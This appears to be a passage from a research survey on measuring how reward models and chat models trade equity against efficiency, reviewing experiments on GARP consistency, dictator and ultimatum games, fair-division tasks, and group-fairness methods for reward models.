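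*Revealed Rationality* (2026) points out that the usual consistency index can equal 1 even when the choices violate GARP, if a rejected allocation cost exactly as much as the chosen one. Measures of how much money someone could extract by exploiting the inconsistent choices don't have this problem. The paper also suggests keeping the model's role fixed within each batch of questions. There is no obvious reason to expect a model to apply the same rule as a charity director in one question and a finance minister in the next.

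Rewording should change the format as well as the vocabulary, for example by using a table instead of a sentence, or describing losses instead of gains. Rewording is especially likely to affect reward models that weight their objectives differently depending on the prompt. ArmoRM, one of the public models in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), predicts 19 objectives, such as helpfulness and verbosity, and combines them in this way, so two prompts about the same allocation could lead to different trade-offs.

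To change the number of recipients, the developer can duplicate each one, so that (9, 1) becomes (9, 9, 1, 1) and (4, 4) becomes (4, 4, 4, 4). A power mean with equal weights ranks the new pair as it ranked the old one, but Charness and Rabin's criterion may not. With δ = 0.45, it favours (4, 4) over (9, 1) but (9, 9, 1, 1) over (4, 4, 4, 4), because duplication doubles the difference in the sum but leaves the difference in the minimum unchanged. A switch in the model's choice is therefore not necessarily a mistake, and the developer needs the judges' answers to the same pairs. The same applies when the developer multiplies all the payoffs by ten.

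The last test compares the model's predictions with the choices of all the judges instead of with their average. Suppose all 600 judges answer a held-out pair and 60% pick (9, 1). If we split them at random into two groups of 300, the groups' shares will typically differ by about 3 percentage points, so we can't expect any model to do much better. The pooled model in the earlier example with five allocations was off by 19 points on (9, 1) and (4, 4). A model that gives the majority's choice a probability of 95% gets every majority right but is off by 35 points on a 60–40 split. If the developer has fitted a separate reward model for each type of judge, the test should combine their predictions in proportion to how common the types are.

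No published study appears to have directly measured how a reward model trades equity against efficiency. The closest method is in *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025), which has reward models score every answer to a multiple-choice question. It converts the scores into shares with the conditional logit formula, then compares these shares with the answers of different groups of people. The same calculation would work for allocations, although the shares depend on the scale of the scores as well as their order.

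### What chat models choose

Researchers have studied chat models much more, beginning with the budget task. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, had GPT-3.5-Turbo divide 100 points between itself and a stranger at 25 different exchange rates, and repeated this 100 times. Its choices scored 0.997 on the consistency index, compared with 0.967 for Americans who did the same task. The estimated p was 0.52 for the model and 0.33 for the people. The model gave itself a weight of 0.51, compared with 0.74 for the people, so it divided the points almost as a spectator would.

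These results depended on how the choices were presented. When Chen and colleagues wrote the exchange rates as "Y points = 1 unit" instead of "1 point = X units", the budgets stayed the same but the model's consistency fell to 0.698. When the model had to pick from 11 options on the budget line, its consistency was 0.871. The choices in both conditions were too inconsistent for the researchers to estimate p.

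Later models handle lists of options better. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) repeated the task with four models. With 21 options, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 still scored above 0.99, but the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B fell to 0.94 and 0.92. When Llama answered all 25 questions at once, its score dropped from 0.97 to 0.76.

A model can choose consistently within one task and still make a different trade-off in another. In Wang and colleagues' dictator games, GPT-4o always gave away exactly half of the money, which looks strongly egalitarian. But *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, NeurIPS 2025) found that the model almost never produced an equal allocation when it had to work one out itself.

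Hosseini and Khanna asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro to find the fairest way to share goods among people who value them differently. In one of their examples, two people share three goods. The first person values them at 45, 20 and 35, and the second at 35, 40 and 25. If the second good is thrown away, each person can get exactly 35. The worse-off person does best when the first gets 45 and the second gets 65, and the total is largest when the first gets 80 and the second gets 40.

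In one problem taken from an earlier experiment, 33% of the human participants proposed the perfectly equal allocation. GPT-4o proposed it once in 100 attempts, and the other models never did. When the models instead chose from a menu of allocations for the same problem, GPT-4o and Claude picked the equal one more than 80% of the time. Across all the menus, Gemini and Llama picked equal allocations less than 2% of the time.

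Part of the reason may be that an equal allocation is hard to find, and picking from a menu avoids the search. The models' explanations show that they often gave out goods one at a time to whoever valued them most, which rarely leads to equality, and that they made mistakes in comparing values. The menu results also don't imply a low p. In nine of the ten original problems, perfect equality was wasteful because another allocation would have made somebody better off and nobody worse off. No power mean with a finite p would rank such a wasteful allocation first among all the possible ones, so GPT-4o's and Claude's choices look more like a dislike of gaps between people.

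A reward model scores allocations it is given, so it could pass every test above while the language model trained on it still fails to find the allocations that the reward model would score highest. The developer should test the trained model separately, on allocations that it generates.

More recent models are stricter about their own share than people are. In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) told each model that it was one of four pirates dividing ten items, and asked it the same questions that 150 people had answered. The newest model they tested was GPT-5.6-Terra.

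| | Found their share acceptable | Declined to swap with another pirate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 73% | 31% |
| Phi-4 14B | 63% | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28% | 26% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 30% | 26% |

The models' criterion depended on the question, as Han and colleagues found by analysing the written reasoning of three models. When asked about acceptability, the models mostly checked whether they had a quarter of the total value or envied another pirate. When asked about swapping, they considered mainly their own gain, unless the allocation was free of envy. An analyst who used only one of these questions could mistake the question's effect for a stable preference.

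Han and colleagues also trained Phi-4 and Gemma 3 27B on the human answers. Phi-4 improved on the acceptability questions by giving the most common human answer, not by learning to distinguish fair from unfair shares. Gemma became much less accurate on the swapping questions. The researchers blame the small dataset rather than this kind of training in general. The comparison with all the judges would detect a model that copies the most common answer.

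### Estimates from games and budgets

In *What Do LLMs Want?*, a Federal Reserve working paper, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) estimate inequality aversion from dictator games. In their model, a player values its own share minus α times its lead over the other player. Apart from noise, a player gives away half of the money if α is above ½ and nothing if α is below ½. Converted from logarithms, their estimates of α are between about 1.5 and 3.7 for eight open-weight models, including Llama 4 Scout, Phi 4 and OLMo 2. Their estimate is 0.17 for Llama 4 Maverick, and they put the human figure at about 0.42. They couldn't estimate α for Gemma 3 because it always gave nothing.

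We can learn little from these estimates about how a model trades equity against efficiency, because the total to be divided is the same whatever the model chooses. The estimates also depend on the model's role. Mistral Small 3.2 recommended giving away about 6% when the prompt made it the player's adviser, but gave away about half when a similar prompt made it the player.

Games in which the model is always ahead also cannot separate altruism from dislike of gaps. Giving the other person more at the model's own expense always narrows the gap in these games, so the two motives predict the same choices. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates a separate weight for each motive, which requires some options where the model gets more than the other person and some where it gets less.

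The size of the stakes affects models differently. Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, had models make offers in ultimatum games worth $10 to $10,000. With every tenfold increase in the stakes, Llama 3.2 3B's average offer fell by 13 percentage points and Gemma 3 27B's rose by 6, while GPT-5 mini's barely changed. These differences may partly reflect the models' predictions about which offers the other player would reject, rather than their views on fairness.

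Two other studies make the model a third party, which is closer to the spectator's position. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) had 20 models assign tasks to 12 recipients, which were smaller language models of varying ability. Efficiency was successes relative to cost. Fairness was 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, calculated from the number of tasks each recipient got.

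| Allocator | Fairness | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.59 | 53.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.49 | 68.9 |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 0.42 | 44.3 |
| Random assignment | 0.82 | 33.8 |
| Always one of the most efficient recipients | 0.25 | 122.2 |

The benchmark measures skill at allocating tasks as well as values, so its results give only limited support to Shi and colleagues' conclusion that most models have a strong utilitarian orientation. GPT-5 did worse than DeepSeek-V3 on both fairness and efficiency, which a preference for efficiency can't explain. A better explanation, which Shi and colleagues also give, is that some of the strongest chat models relied too much on the recipients' initial ratings and too little on their actual results. Random assignment would have beaten 15 of the 20 models on the leaderboard's overall score, which is fairness times efficiency.

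Changing the instructions gives clearer evidence. When Shi and colleagues limited DeepSeek-V3's reasoning to one sentence, its fairness fell from 0.59 to 0.45 and its efficiency rose. Threatening to penalise inequality raised fairness by 0.08 on average across ten models but usually lowered efficiency.

Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Social Policy of Large Language Models*, had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 divide the social budgets of Spain and Germany among 12 areas. On average, the models gave about 15% to pensions and older people, whereas European countries spend 40–45%. They gave about 9% to housing, which actually gets around 2%. We can't calculate p from these budgets, because nobody specified how much each person would gain from spending in each area. The European figures are also what governments spend, which may differ from what citizens would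 choose.

### Why a chat model's choices say little about its reward model

Even a well-designed experiment on a chat model doesn't reveal the reward model behind it. Under the ideal solution for training with a KL penalty, the log odds between two responses are

(log odds in the starting model) + β × (difference in reward scores)

A trained model can pick (4, 4) over (9, 1) 80% of the time even if the reward model favours (9, 1). If the starting model picked (4, 4) 90% of the time, training made the equal split less likely. The log odds of picking it fell from 2.20 to 1.39, so if β is 5, the reward model scores (9, 1) about 0.16 higher. An analyst needs both models and β to calculate this, but developers often don't release the starting model or say what β was.

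A chat model's training also rarely relies on a single reward model. The model's choices may reflect other rewards, the system prompt and example answers written by people. It may also recognise a famous experiment. In a study by Cook and colleagues, Phi 4's justification for one of its offers was that people commonly accept 40–50% in such games, which is a research finding rather than a judgement about fairness.

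If the analyst only has access to a chat model, its probabilities are more informative than its answers. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) shows that when a model must choose by producing a single token, its choice follows the conditional logit model exactly, with the model's raw output scores as the utilities. The analyst can see how strongly the model favours an option without repeating the question many times. The paper recommends checking that these utilities are stable before fitting any parameters. The utilities describe the chat model and are not the reward model's scores.

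### Equal outcomes and equal accuracy

Papers on "fair" reward models often aim instead to predict every group's preferences equally well. A reward model can do this without favouring equal outcomes, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose some judges follow the sum rule and others follow maximin. A reward model that follows maximin favours equal outcomes, but it mispredicts the sum-rule judges on every pair where the two groups disagree. A personalised model could predict both groups perfectly without determining which allocation to choose.

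*PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) compared accuracy for users with common and uncommon preferences on two datasets, Personal-LLM and DSP, and found large gaps.

| Method | Personal-LLM, minority | Personal-LLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley-Terry model | 57% | 88% | 31% | 79% |
| Giving minority answers more weight | 73% | 90% | 73% | 76% |
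| PAFO | 75% | 91% | 74% | 79% |

On DSP, the ordinary model predicted the minority's preferences wrongly more than half the time. PAFO trains a specialised model for each group, then trains a single model to reproduce the specialised models' score differences. It needs each user's group only during training. Simply giving minorities' answers more weight produced most of the same improvement for them, although on DSP it lowered accuracy for the majority by about 2 percentage points.

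*From Efficiency to Equity* (Gowaikar, Berard and colleagues, 2025) measures how unevenly a model's accuracy in predicting preferences is spread across users. It uses the Gini coefficient and Atkinson's index, which economists normally apply to incomes, but a low Gini coefficient here doesn't show how the model would divide money. *Towards Reward Fairness in RLHF* (2025) uses "fairness" to mean how evenly reward scores are spread across different kinds of data, such as questions about helpfulness and harmlessness. A model could satisfy either definition and still rank allocations by their total, even if its developer wanted it to prioritize the worst-off recipient.
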